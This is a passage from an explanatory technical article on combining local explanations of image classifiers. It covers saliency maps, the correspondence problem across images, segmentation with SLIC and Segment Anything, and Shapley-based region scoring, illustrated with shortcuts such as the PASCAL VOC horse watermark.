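# Aggregating Local Explanations of Image Classifiers Without Semantic Labels

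## Why explanations of single images are hard to combine

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores it for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Nobody writes their rules for turning pixels into scores, because training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the output fits a set of labelled examples. A local explanation describes why a classifier gave its output for one image. The most common kind is a saliency map, which scores every pixel by its influence on the output and is usually drawn as a heatmap.

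Single pixels mean little to people, so many explanation methods work with regions. A region is a set of pixels marked out by a segmentation method, and its mask is a yes-or-no map of which pixels belong to it. Older segmentation methods cut an image into superpixels, which are small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, while newer models such as Segment Anything follow the outlines of objects and their parts. A region score is a number for how much a region contributed to the classifier's output on its image. One simple way to compute it is to average the saliency map over the mask.

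A local explanation covers one image. Someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on for horses in general needs an aggregated explanation, a summary of many local explanations that describes the classifier's behaviour over a class or a dataset. Many papers call this a global explanation. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) gives the example of a wood stork. A global explanation could indicate how far a model depends on the long, heavy, curved beak to recognise the species, whereas a local one covers only the bird in one photograph.

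### Shortcuts and the PASCAL VOC horses

Much of the interest in aggregated explanations comes from shortcuts, which are features that predict the class in the training data but not in general. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) list several that researchers have found in practice, including snow behind huskies and ink markings beside malignant skin lesions. A classifier with a shortcut can score well for years if the test images come from the same source as the training images, but it fails when the feature is absent. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note that these failures often affect particular subgroups.

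In the standard example, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older model that summarises small patches of texture across the image and feeds the summary to a linear model. Average precision on "horse" was almost the same for both, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. The paper then computed saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model, splitting it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed, until every pixel has a share. The network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted almost nothing but the bottom left corner, which on inspection contained a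 copyright tag.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that about one fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, in both the training and test sets. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in nearly a decade of heavy use of the benchmark. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Erasing the tag hardly changed the network's output, by contrast. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to the automatic collection of the photographs from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark.

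Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, and a later controlled experiment suggests that this was to be expected. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of a varying share of the zebra training images. They then compared accuracy on clean and watermarked test sets. The two accuracies stayed close until more than a quarter of the zebra training images had watermarks. The PASCAL VOC proportion, one in five, is below that level.

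### Reading explanations one at a time

In the PASCAL VOC case, a local explanation exposed the shortcut, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that in the extreme case one test image is enough. This raises the question of why anyone needs more than a reviewer who inspects many heatmaps by hand.

One difficulty is the number of maps a reviewer has to look at. If a fifth of a class's images carry the tag, and the map for each of those images shows it, a reviewer who looks at 14 random maps has a 95% chance of seeing the tag at least once. If the tag is on one image in a hundred, the reviewer needs 299 maps for the same chance. These counts are for one class, and ImageNet, the usual large benchmark, has a thousand. At a minute per map, one person would need about 166 hours to review all of PASCAL VOC, and would have to start again whenever someone retrained the model.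 The counts of 14 and 299 may also be too low, since Hinns and Martens warn that a saliency map may fail to show a shortcut on some of the images where the classifier uses it.

Reviewers can also look at the evidence without recognising what it shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed a second shortcut, this time in the neural network. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software pads oblong photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers found this only after a computer had grouped the maps, and they describe expert review of individual heatmaps as "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well".

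Explanations of single images are more useful to a reviewer who already suspects a problem. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) concludes from an exercise that such tools help "only if you know to check". In the exercise, a classifier trained with a marker planted in the corner of one class's images reaches 98.0% accuracy on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones. The peak of a plain saliency map falls on the marker's corner in 96% of marked images, and the peak of Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses a network's late internal layers, does so in 100%. Computing these rates required knowing which corner to count. On clean images, where the corner is empty, Grad-CAM's peak still lands there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the saliency map. A reviewer who didn't know about the marker would see a highlighted empty corner and might well dismiss it as noise.

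In practice, people look at a few maps and generalise. *ExSum* (2022) contrasts claims about a model's performance, which rest on test-set statistics, with claims about its behaviour, which people mostly derive informally from one or a few explanations. For *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), by contrast, researchers examined several hundred ImageNet pictures together with their influence maps. They found, among other things, that the model often infers the class of a small target, such as a ping-pong ball, from its surroundings. But examining that many images took the effort of a research project, and the researchers already had a computed score to guide where they looked.

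A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, can read the explanations in place of a person, but its output is also hard to combine. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) blacked out the parts of each image that a heatmap marked as unimportant and asked such a model to judge whether what remained justified the prediction. On 200 images, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human scores at 0.54, while human scorers correlated with one another at 0.71. GPT-4o-mini is small and old by now, and a current model may well close the gap. However, the method produces one written description per image, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that nobody can read many descriptions for each classifier either. They therefore count images in four categories, according to whether the prediction was right and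 whether the highlighted area fitted it. When they trained 31 cat-and-dog classifiers, some of them with a red dot on every cat picture, the share of problem cases tracked the biased training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value. The counts can suggest that a classifier has a problem, but they cannot identify the red dot as the cause, because they don't connect what the classifier used in one picture with what it used in the next.

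### Why tables are easier

For data in tables, that connection comes free. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, explain a model that predicts mortality from 79 measurements on each of 14,407 people. For each person, every measurement receives a Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution to the prediction over all sets of the other measurements that could be available. Write $\phi_j(x_i)$ for the value of measurement $j$ for person $i$. The usual aggregate, as *φ-Table* (2025) describes it, is the average size of these values over $n$ people:

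$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

The formula works because $j$ refers to the same feature in every row. If column 1 is age, it is age for all 14,407 people, so an average over the column is about age.

Even in tabular data, averaging can hide important effects. Lundberg and colleagues show that a measurement with low average importance can matter a great deal for a few people, as some abnormal blood tests do, so they plot each person's value as a separate dot. These plots depend on shared columns as much as the average does, since the dots for blood pressure can share an axis because they all concern the same measurement.

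Images have no fixed features like the columns of a table. The pixel 40 rows down and 200 across may show an ear in one photograph and a fence in another of the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with ships. In some photographs the network's evidence for "ship" lies in the wheelhouse, in others in the sails or the bow, and averaging the heatmaps produces a warm patch in the middle of the frame. Regions fit the content of each picture better than pixels do, but are even harder to match across pictures. A segmentation method may cut one photograph into five regions and the next into thirty, and region 3 of the first has no counterpart in the second. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) state in *MorphoSHAP* that neither pixels nor arbitrary superpixels have a direct correspondence across images.

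### The correspondence problem

Explanations of single images are hard to combine because they lack a correspondence, a rule for deciding which regions in different images count as the same kind of thing. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of region $j$ in image $i$, which on its own refers only to that image. A correspondence is a function $c$ that assigns each pair $(i,j)$ to a group $g$. One can then collect all the scores for which $c(i,j)=g$ and average, rank or plot them, as with a column of a table. The choice of $c$ also determines what an aggregated explanation can describe, since regions assigned to different groups cannot contribute to the same finding.

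Rathore and Tadepalli reject matching regions across images by hand, which they call the brute-force solution, because it is labour-intensive. Reviewing heatmaps has the same problem. There are three kinds of automatic rule, which match regions by position, by appearance or by name.

The easiest way to match regions across images is by their position in the frame, since no one has to decide what the regions show. This works for features that stay in one place, but Hinns and Martens observe that averaging positions will obscure watermarks that can appear anywhere in the image. Achara and colleagues sort the images into groups first, because a pattern confined to a subset of the images can vanish from a dataset-wide average.

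Under the second rule, regions correspond if they look alike, which can mean similar colour and texture, similar features computed inside a neural network, or similar geometry. Prabhakaran and colleagues use geometry, sorting shapes into eight sizes and six types, such as circle or rectangle, so that a small circle in one image matches a small circle in any other. This gives a fixed set of categories for the whole dataset, but a wheel and an eye can fall into the same category.

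The third rule groups regions by semantic label, a word for what a region shows. All regions labeled "watermark" are grouped together, regardless of their position or lettering. Hinns and Martens build their segment attribution tables this way. The rule requires a source of correct labels. The rules can also be combined. Rathore and Tadepalli have people name the parts in a small set of images, then copy the names to other images by matching similar-looking features.

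### A four-image example

In the following invented example, a classifier has labelled four photographs "horse", and a segmentation model has divided each into a few regions, numbered in no particular order. Each region has a score for its contribution to the output "horse".

| Image | Region | Score | What a person sees there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | grass |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | head |
| 1 | 3 | 0.30 | watermark, bottom left |
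| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | head |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | grass |
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 | watermark, top right |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | sky |
| 3 | 3 | 0.35 | head |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | grass |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | head |

Treating the region number as a table column would give meaningless averages. The average score of "region 1" is about 0.31, which combines the scores of two patches of grass, a horse's head and a watermark.

A reader can tell from the last column which rows belong together, but the segmentation model does not produce that column. It outputs ten masks, and the scoring method gives each one a number. A person, or another model that can name what a region shows, has to supply the words "head", "grass", "sky" and "watermark". Explain Any Concept scores Segment Anything's regions within one image, and Hinns and Martens say it does not inherently support aggregation because those regions have no labels by default.

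## Dividing images into regions with segmentation models

A segmentation method must divide each image into regions before they can be matched across images. If it puts a watermark and the grass around it into one region, no later step can separate their effects. SLIC, one of the most widely used older methods, groups pixels by colour and position alone. Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, learned to outline objects from over a billion masks.

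### SLIC superpixels

*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) bases SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) on k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means assigns every data point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In SLIC, each data point is a pixel, with two coordinates for its position and three for its colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which small distances roughly match the differences people see.

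The user chooses the number of superpixels, $k$, and a compactness setting, $m$. For an image of $N$ pixels, SLIC places the centres on a regular grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$. It then moves each centre to the point in its 3×3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, which keeps centres off edges. Each centre competes only for the pixels in a square of side $2S$ around it, and each pixel joins the centre at the smallest distance. *gSLICr* (2015) gives that distance as

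$$D = d_{lab} + \frac{m}{S}\, d_{xy}$$

where $d_{lab}$ is the difference in colour and $d_{xy}$ the distance in pixels. SLIC then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and starts the next round. According to *Scalable Simple Linear Iterative Clustering (SSLIC) Using a Generic and Parallel Approach* (2018), the rounds end when the centres barely move or when a preset limit is reached, and a final pass deals with fragments that have no connection to their centre.

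For an image of 224×224 pixels and $k=49$, $S=32$. *Power-SLIC* (2020) gives the default compactness as $m=10$, so each pixel of distance counts as much as about 0.31 units of colour difference. If a pixel lies 12 pixels from centre A and 20 from centre B, its position adds 3.75 units for A and 6.25 for B, so it joins A unless its colour is closer to B's by more than 2.5 units. A higher $m$ gives position more weight, so the superpixels follow the grid more than the contours in the image.

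This produces about 49 superpixels of similar size, with each pixel in exactly one. However, the procedure does not depend on what the picture shows, so a brown horse in front of a brown fence may share a superpixel with the fence, while a black-and-white cow is split into many superpixels.

### Segment Anything's automatic mode

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained a model that returns a mask in response to a prompt, such as a point or a box. A large network processes the image once, and a small decoder then turns each prompt into masks in about 50 milliseconds. A single point is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model outputs three masks per point, typically for a whole object, a part and a subpart. It also estimates the quality of each mask as its intersection over union (IoU) with the unknown correct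 mask, meaning the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together.

In automatic mode no person has to click. The software supplies the points and filters what comes back:

1. It prompts the model at each point of a 32×32 grid. With three masks per point, the 1,024 points yield 3,072 candidates.
2. It discards candidates with a predicted IoU below 0.88.
3. It discards candidates with an unstable outline. The decoder scores every pixel, and the mask consists of the pixels that score above 0. If cutoffs of −1 and +1 give masks with an IoU below 0.95, the candidate goes.
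4. It removes duplicates by drawing a rectangle around each mask. Where two rectangles have an IoU above 0.7, only the mask with the higher predicted quality stays.

To build their dataset, Mintun and colleagues also ran the procedure on 20 zoomed-in crops of each image, dropped masks that covered at least 95% of the image, and removed specks and filled holes smaller than 100 pixels. Cropping and the cleanup of small specks and holes are off by default in the copy of the code that NHERI SimCenter's *brails.processors.vlm_segmenter.segment_anything.automatic_mask_generator module* documents.

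Step 4 removes near-duplicate masks but keeps masks of parts that overlap the mask of the whole object. When one rectangle lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. If the rectangle around a horse's head has a quarter of the area of the one around the horse, the IoU is 0.25, so step 4 keeps both masks.

The output is a list with one record per mask. Meta's example notebook *Automatically generating object masks with SAM* lists seven fields in each record. The values below are invented for a mask of a horse's head in a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 pixels high.

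| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `segmentation` | the mask | a 480×640 array, true on the head and false elsewhere |
| `area` | number of pixels in the mask | 21,480 |
| `bbox` | rectangle around the mask: left, top, width, height | 212, 60, 170, 205 |
| `predicted_iou` | the model's estimate of the mask's quality | 0.94 |
| `point_coords` | the grid point that produced the mask | 290, 142.5 |
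| `stability_score` | how little the mask changes with the cutoff | 0.97 |
| `crop_box` | the part of the image the model was looking at | 0, 0, 640, 480 |

No field holds a class name. In the notebook, a denser configuration returns 90 such records for one photograph of a dog.

The names are missing because the training data had none. Mintun and colleagues first had professional annotators outline objects with the model's help. They suggested that annotators pick things they could name or describe, but did not collect the names. For the next batch, a detector with the single category "object" found the obvious items, and annotators added the rest. Finally, the model segmented 11 million images on its own, which produced 99.1% of the 1.1 billion masks. According to the dataset's documentation, the masks come with "no categories or text". The training loss compares a predicted mask with a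 reference mask and has no term for what the object is, so the model could learn to outline horses without connecting them to a word. Newer models such as SAM 3 segment whatever a short phrase describes, so their regions have names from the start.

The outlines are good. Annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks from 500 images, and 94% of the original masks had an IoU above 0.90 with their corrected versions. People editing an existing mask may leave small errors in place, so this figure is probably somewhat too high.

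### Turning masks into regions

SLIC's superpixels cover the image without overlapping, so they can go straight into a scoring method. Segment Anything's masks overlap and leave gaps. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) describes a method, DSEG-LIME, that cleans up these masks before scoring. It was designed to explain one image at a time, but several of its steps would also affect an aggregated explanation.

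Overlap is the most immediate problem. Suppose a horse scores 0.6 and its head, as a separate mask, scores 0.4. Adding the two counts the head twice. Methods that hide regions to measure their effect also run into a contradiction, because they cannot hide the whole horse and leave its head visible. Knab and colleagues compute what share of each mask lies inside each other mask:

$$\text{overlap}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{|s_1\cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

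If the share is high enough, $s_2$ becomes a child of $s_1$ in a tree. For example, the head's mask becomes a child of the horse's mask. Scoring starts with the masks that have no parent.

The tree also lets a user choose how finely the method divides objects. At a depth of two, the method replaces the highest-scoring regions with their parts and scores again. For a single image, this adds detail where it is most useful. Across many images, it creates a selection effect, because heads become regions only in photographs where the whole horse scored highly. The average score for "head" would then leave out photographs in which the horse had little influence on the classifier's output. Stopping at the top level avoids this but hides any difference between head and legs. The regions may still not match across photographs, since the filters may keep a mask of the whole horse in one and only its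 parts in another.

Removing small masks and then filling the gaps can attribute a small object's effect to the wrong region. Knab and colleagues drop masks smaller than 500 pixels, then assign every uncovered pixel to the nearest remaining region. A copyright tag of 60 by 8 pixels covers only 480 pixels, so its mask would be dropped. If the nearest region is grass, the tag becomes part of the grass, and so does its effect on the classifier. An aggregated explanation of the PASCAL VOC horses could then wrongly indicate that the classifier relies on grass. Leaving small or uncovered areas out of the scoring would avoid this error but would still miss the tag.

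Differences in the number of regions per image can distort averages. SLIC lets the user set the approximate number, whereas with Segment Anything it depends on the image, and the images in Knab and colleagues' test had about 21 regions on average. If a horse's head is one region with a score of 0.40 in one photograph and four regions with scores of 0.10 each in another, the average over the five regions is 0.16, although the head contributed 0.40 in both photographs. Adding up the head's scores within each photograph before averaging solves this, provided the scores can meaningfully be added.

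### How the division changes the explanation

Much of the evidence on this comes from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that scores regions by hiding them. LIME makes a few hundred copies of the image, paints over a random set of regions in each, for example with an average colour, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the results. Let $z_j$ be 1 if region $j$ is visible in a copy and 0 if it is hidden. The linear model is

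$$g(z)=b+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

and LIME chooses the weights that minimise $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$. Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the copy, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies in which fewer regions are hidden. The weight $w_j$ is the region score. The segmentation fixes how many weights there are and what each one refers to.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested how much this matters compared with the scoring formula. They took apart several methods of this family, starting from RISE, which scores a region by the classifier's average output over the copies where it is visible. By recombining the stages they built over 300 pipelines, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. For the division into regions they used either a 7×7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres. Their quality measure hides the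 image step by step, once from the least important pixels and once from the most important, and subtracts the average class scores. A larger difference means that the explanation ranked the pixels better. These are the averages, in percentage points, when every pixel in a region has the same score:

| Scoring formula | 7×7 grid | SLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop when the region is hidden | 14.9 | 17.1 |
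| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| SHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula within a column makes a difference of at most 1.2 points. A fifth formula did worse, especially on the grid, but Pihlgren and Främling tested it with only the two simplest ways of choosing what to hide.

The number of copies mattered far more than either choice. With random hiding, LIME's average rose from 6.8 points at 50 copies to 24.1 at 400. The formula also mattered at 50 copies, where RISE scored 16.0, probably because LIME had to fit 50 unknowns (49 weights and an intercept) from 50 results. Segmentation is therefore one of the larger influences but not the largest. The experiment compared squares only with superpixels and did not test object outlines.

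Knab and colleagues tested object outlines by putting Segment Anything's regions into LIME and comparing them with regions from SLIC and three other older methods, which they tuned to give similar numbers of regions. They used EfficientNetB4 to classify 100 selected ImageNet images, and each explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring regions. With standard LIME, hiding those regions changed the prediction for 72 images when the regions came from Segment Anything, compared with 39 for SLIC and 44 for the best of the other methods. When the researchers instead hid everything except the explanation, the methods performed almost equally well, and the prediction stayed the same for 77 images with Segment Anything, 74 with SLIC and 79 with Watershed, another superpixel method.

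Segment Anything probably owes much of its advantage in the first test to keeping an object in one piece. Hiding a single region can remove the whole dog, whereas SLIC splits the dog into several superpixels and the explanation includes at most three. The advantage also depends on the classifier, shrinking to 56 images against 40 with ResNet-101 and to 82 against 74 with a vision transformer. Another test removes regions one after another and tracks the classifier's confidence. There, Segment Anything did worse than SLIC with standard LIME (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better) but clearly better with three improved versions of LIME (0.44 to 0.50 against about 0.82).

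People more clearly preferred the Segment Anything explanations. In a study with 87 participants and 20 of the images, these explanations averaged 4.16 out of 5, against 3.01 for SLIC, and were rated best in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. Knab and colleagues caution that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works.

In medical imaging, regular blocks scored better than anatomical outlines on most tests, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the explanation. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explained a network that outlines the lymph nodes and spleen in CT scans. They used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, and divided each scan in three ways: into about nine whole organs, into regular blocks, and into blocks cut along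 organ boundaries. They then hid regions, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the gap in score between the two orders, scaled so that different scores are comparable. When the score was the network's support for its original outline, the gap was 0.83 with regular blocks, 0.81 with cut blocks and 0.68 with whole organs. When the score measured spurious detections, the gap was 0.67 with cut blocks, 0.53 with whole organs and 0.48 with regular blocks.

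Regular blocks have an unfair advantage in the first comparison because they often contain the target itself. Hiding a block that contains the spleen ruins the outline of the spleen, but this doesn't show a doctor which surroundings influenced the network. The blocks also include background that the organ-based divisions leave out. Brioso and colleagues conclude that such tests mix up the quality of the scores with the definition of the regions. They consider the organ-shaped regions easier to interpret, but this is their own reading of the maps. No clinicians took part, and the test covered only eight scans.

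The most direct evidence that the division can hide a shortcut comes from scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and applies LIME to invoices, budgets and forms. It compares superpixels with plain grids and with boxes around the text from text-recognition software. Agreement in the table is the correlation between the region rankings of repeated LIME runs. Insertion reveals regions in order of importance and deletion hides them, so a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

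| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes do well on all three measures, but a grid of 16 rectangles drawn without regard to the text has the highest agreement between runs. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowers agreement below SLIC's. Agreement therefore seems to depend at least as much on having few regions as on having meaningful ones.

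Turning the uncovered part of the page into one additional region lowers the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, even though the text boxes stay the same. Part of this drop probably comes from the test itself, because a background that counts as a region stays black until the test inserts it.

The shortcut in RVL-CDIP is an identification code that is printed on many pages and differs between document classes. Earlier research found that such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. LIME with SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, because the superpixels merged the small code with the paper around it. Combining the SLIC explanations across the dataset would therefore have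 revealed little sign of the code. However, Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages because text boxes had succeeded on them, so the comparison does not show how often SLIC would catch a shortcut that text boxes miss, such as a stain in an empty margin.

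## Scoring unnamed regions in a single image

Two ways to score regions are averaging a saliency map over each mask and fitting LIME's linear model. *Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Shapley values to score regions from Segment Anything. Newer methods run much faster than EAC and score higher on most of the same tests, but they still hide and reveal regions to see how the classifier's output changes.

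EAC explains one prediction in three steps:

1. Segment Anything divides the image into regions. Sun and colleagues call these regions concepts, although nothing yet connects them with regions in other images.
2. A small model learns to imitate the classifier on this one image.
3. A sampling procedure uses the small model to estimate each region's Shapley value. The user then sees the image with everything but the highest-scoring regions masked out.

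### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In EAC, the players are the regions of one image. Write $u(S)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to its original class when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The marginal contribution of region $i$ to that set is

$$\Delta_i(S)=u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)$$

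How much a region adds depends on what is already visible, so the Shapley value averages over all possible sets of other regions. For an image with $n$ regions, it is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}\sum_{|S|=k}\Delta_i(S)$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of $k$ regions that do not include $i$. In other words, one averages the region's contributions to sets of each size, and then averages those averages. (The formula in *Explain Any Concept* gives the size of the sets as one too high, which is evidently a slip.)

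Suppose a photograph has three regions: a horse's head, a watermark and some grass. The table shows invented "horse" outputs for all eight combinations of these regions.

| Visible regions | Output for "horse" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| head | 0.65 |
| watermark | 0.55 |
| grass | 0.05 |
| head and watermark | 0.90 |
| head and grass | 0.75 |
| watermark and grass | 0.65 |
| all three | 0.95 |

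With nothing else visible, the head raises the output from 0.05 to 0.65, a contribution of 0.60. It adds 0.35 if the watermark is already visible and 0.70 if the grass is, for an average of 0.525. If both are visible, it adds 0.30. The head's Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{head}}=\frac{0.60+0.525+0.30}{3}=0.475$$

The same steps give $(0.50+0.425+0.20)/3=0.375$ for the watermark and $(0+0.10+0.05)/3=0.05$ for the grass.

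The three values add up to 0.90, the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden. Shapley values always add up to this difference, but the effects of hiding regions one at a time generally do not. Hiding only the watermark lowers the output by 0.20, because the head still supports "horse". A reviewer who ran only this test might think the watermark fairly unimportant, even though the watermark alone can raise the output to 0.55.

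### Sampling and the surrogate

The number of combinations doubles with every additional region. An image with 21 regions, the average in Knab and colleagues' test of DSEG-LIME, has about 2.1 million combinations, and one with 40 regions has over a trillion. EAC therefore uses Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the full average with an average over $K$ randomly drawn sets:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_i(S_k)$$

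This approximates the Shapley value only if every set size is equally likely. Flipping a coin for each region would produce mostly medium-sized sets.

Sun and colleagues set the number of samples to 50,000, which is probably more than most images need. If a region's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error of their average is about 0.009 with 500 samples and 0.001 with 50,000. With 50,000 samples, they needed more than 24 hours to explain one image with the real classifier.

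To save time, EAC trains a surrogate, a small model that stands in for the classifier. Its input is a list $b$ with one entry per region, 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. The surrogate is

$$f'(b)=f_{fc}(h(b))$$

Here $f_{fc}$ is the classifier's final layer, which turns a list of internal features into class probabilities. In ResNet-50, the network in the main experiments, this layer takes 2,048 features and outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes. The function $h$ replaces everything before the final layer and predicts the 2,048 features from the list of visible regions. EAC creates training examples by masking random regions and recording the real classifier's probabilities. It then keeps the final layer fixed and adjusts $h$ until the surrogate's probabilities are close to the recorded ones.

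Since $h$ only has to work for one image, it can be very simple. EAC uses a single linear layer, so each region adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever else is visible. Regions can interact only when the final layer converts the scores into probabilities. Zaval and Ozer (2024), in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*, added a nonlinear layer to $h$ and reported better performance.

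Reusing the final layer also limits EAC to classifiers whose weights the user can access. Knab and colleagues consider this its main drawback, whereas Sun and colleagues describe EAC as independent of the particular network. EAC does work on more than one type of network, and *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) lists results for four, including a vision transformer. But unlike LIME, it cannot explain a classifier that users can reach only through an online service.

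### What replaces a hidden region

Classifiers need a complete image, so a method that hides a region has to fill it with something, commonly black or the image's average colour. The fill can distort the scores in several ways.

A fill that resembles the hidden region hides very little. Suppose the fill in the three-region example is a green so close to the grass that the classifier responds to it as it would to grass. Hiding the grass then doesn't change the output, whichever other regions are hidden. The grass's score drops from 0.05 to 0, while the head's rises to 0.50 and the watermark's to 0.40, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same.

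Filling a region with the image's average colour can make scores inconsistent across images, which matters when explanations are aggregated. The fill is greenish in a photograph of a meadow and grey in one of a street, so grass would tend to get lower scores in the meadow photographs even if the classifier relied on it equally in both. A fixed colour avoids this inconsistency, but it still conceals some kinds of region better than others.

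The fill can also act as evidence. The PASCAL VOC network that associated plain blue borders with aeroplanes might also associate a blue fill with them. Segment Anything's accurate outlines can add to the problem, since masking a horse along its outline leaves a flat, horse-shaped patch. A classifier that relies on outlines could still recognise the horse, which would make that region's score too low. Masking superpixels or grid squares leaves less informative patches.

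Even a neutral fill creates images unlike any the classifier saw in training, so some of the change in output may be due to the strange image rather than the missing region. Pihlgren and Främling softened the edges of their masks so that each region fades into the fill. Knab and colleagues suggest that a generative model could paint a plausible replacement, but a model that fills in a patch of grass based on its surroundings may well paint more grass. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) instead applies the mask inside the network's layers.

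### Insertion and deletion tests

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real classifier, so researchers indirectly test fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the classifier computes. An insertion test starts with the whole image hidden and reveals its parts from the highest score to the lowest. A deletion test starts with the full image and hides the parts in the same order. Both tests record the classifier's output at each step. If the most important parts come first, the output should rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion.

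The result is the average height of the output curve, or the area under it. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, in *ShapBPT* (2026), define the two areas with integrals. In the notation used here, with $S_q$ as the most important fraction $q$ of the image and $N$ as the whole image, they are

$$\text{insertion}=\int_0^1 u(S_q)\,dq \qquad \text{deletion}=\int_0^1 u(N\setminus S_q)\,dq$$

Papers often multiply the areas by 100.

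In the three-region example, the scores rank the head first, the watermark second and the grass last. If the regions count as equal steps, the output during insertion goes from 0.05 to 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95, and the area under the straight lines between these points is 0.68. During deletion, the output goes from 0.95 to 0.65, 0.05 and 0.05, for an area of 0.40. Reversing the order would give 0.40 for insertion and 0.68 for deletion.

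Both tests use only the order of the regions. Scores of 0.475, 0.375 and 0.05 get the same result as scores of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01, although the second set makes the watermark look negligible. The order may be enough for someone who wants to look at the most important regions in one image. But an average over many images depends on the sizes of the scores, which these tests do not check.

The choice of fill also affects the tests. Pihlgren and Främling cite earlier research in which insertion and deletion ranked explanations inconsistently when the fill changed. In their own comparison, they subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result because the difference is a more reliable measure. Methods that calculate scores by hiding regions may also have an advantage, because the tests use much the same operation.

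### EAC's results

Sun and colleagues tested EAC with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The table compares EAC with some of the methods they ran on superpixels. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.

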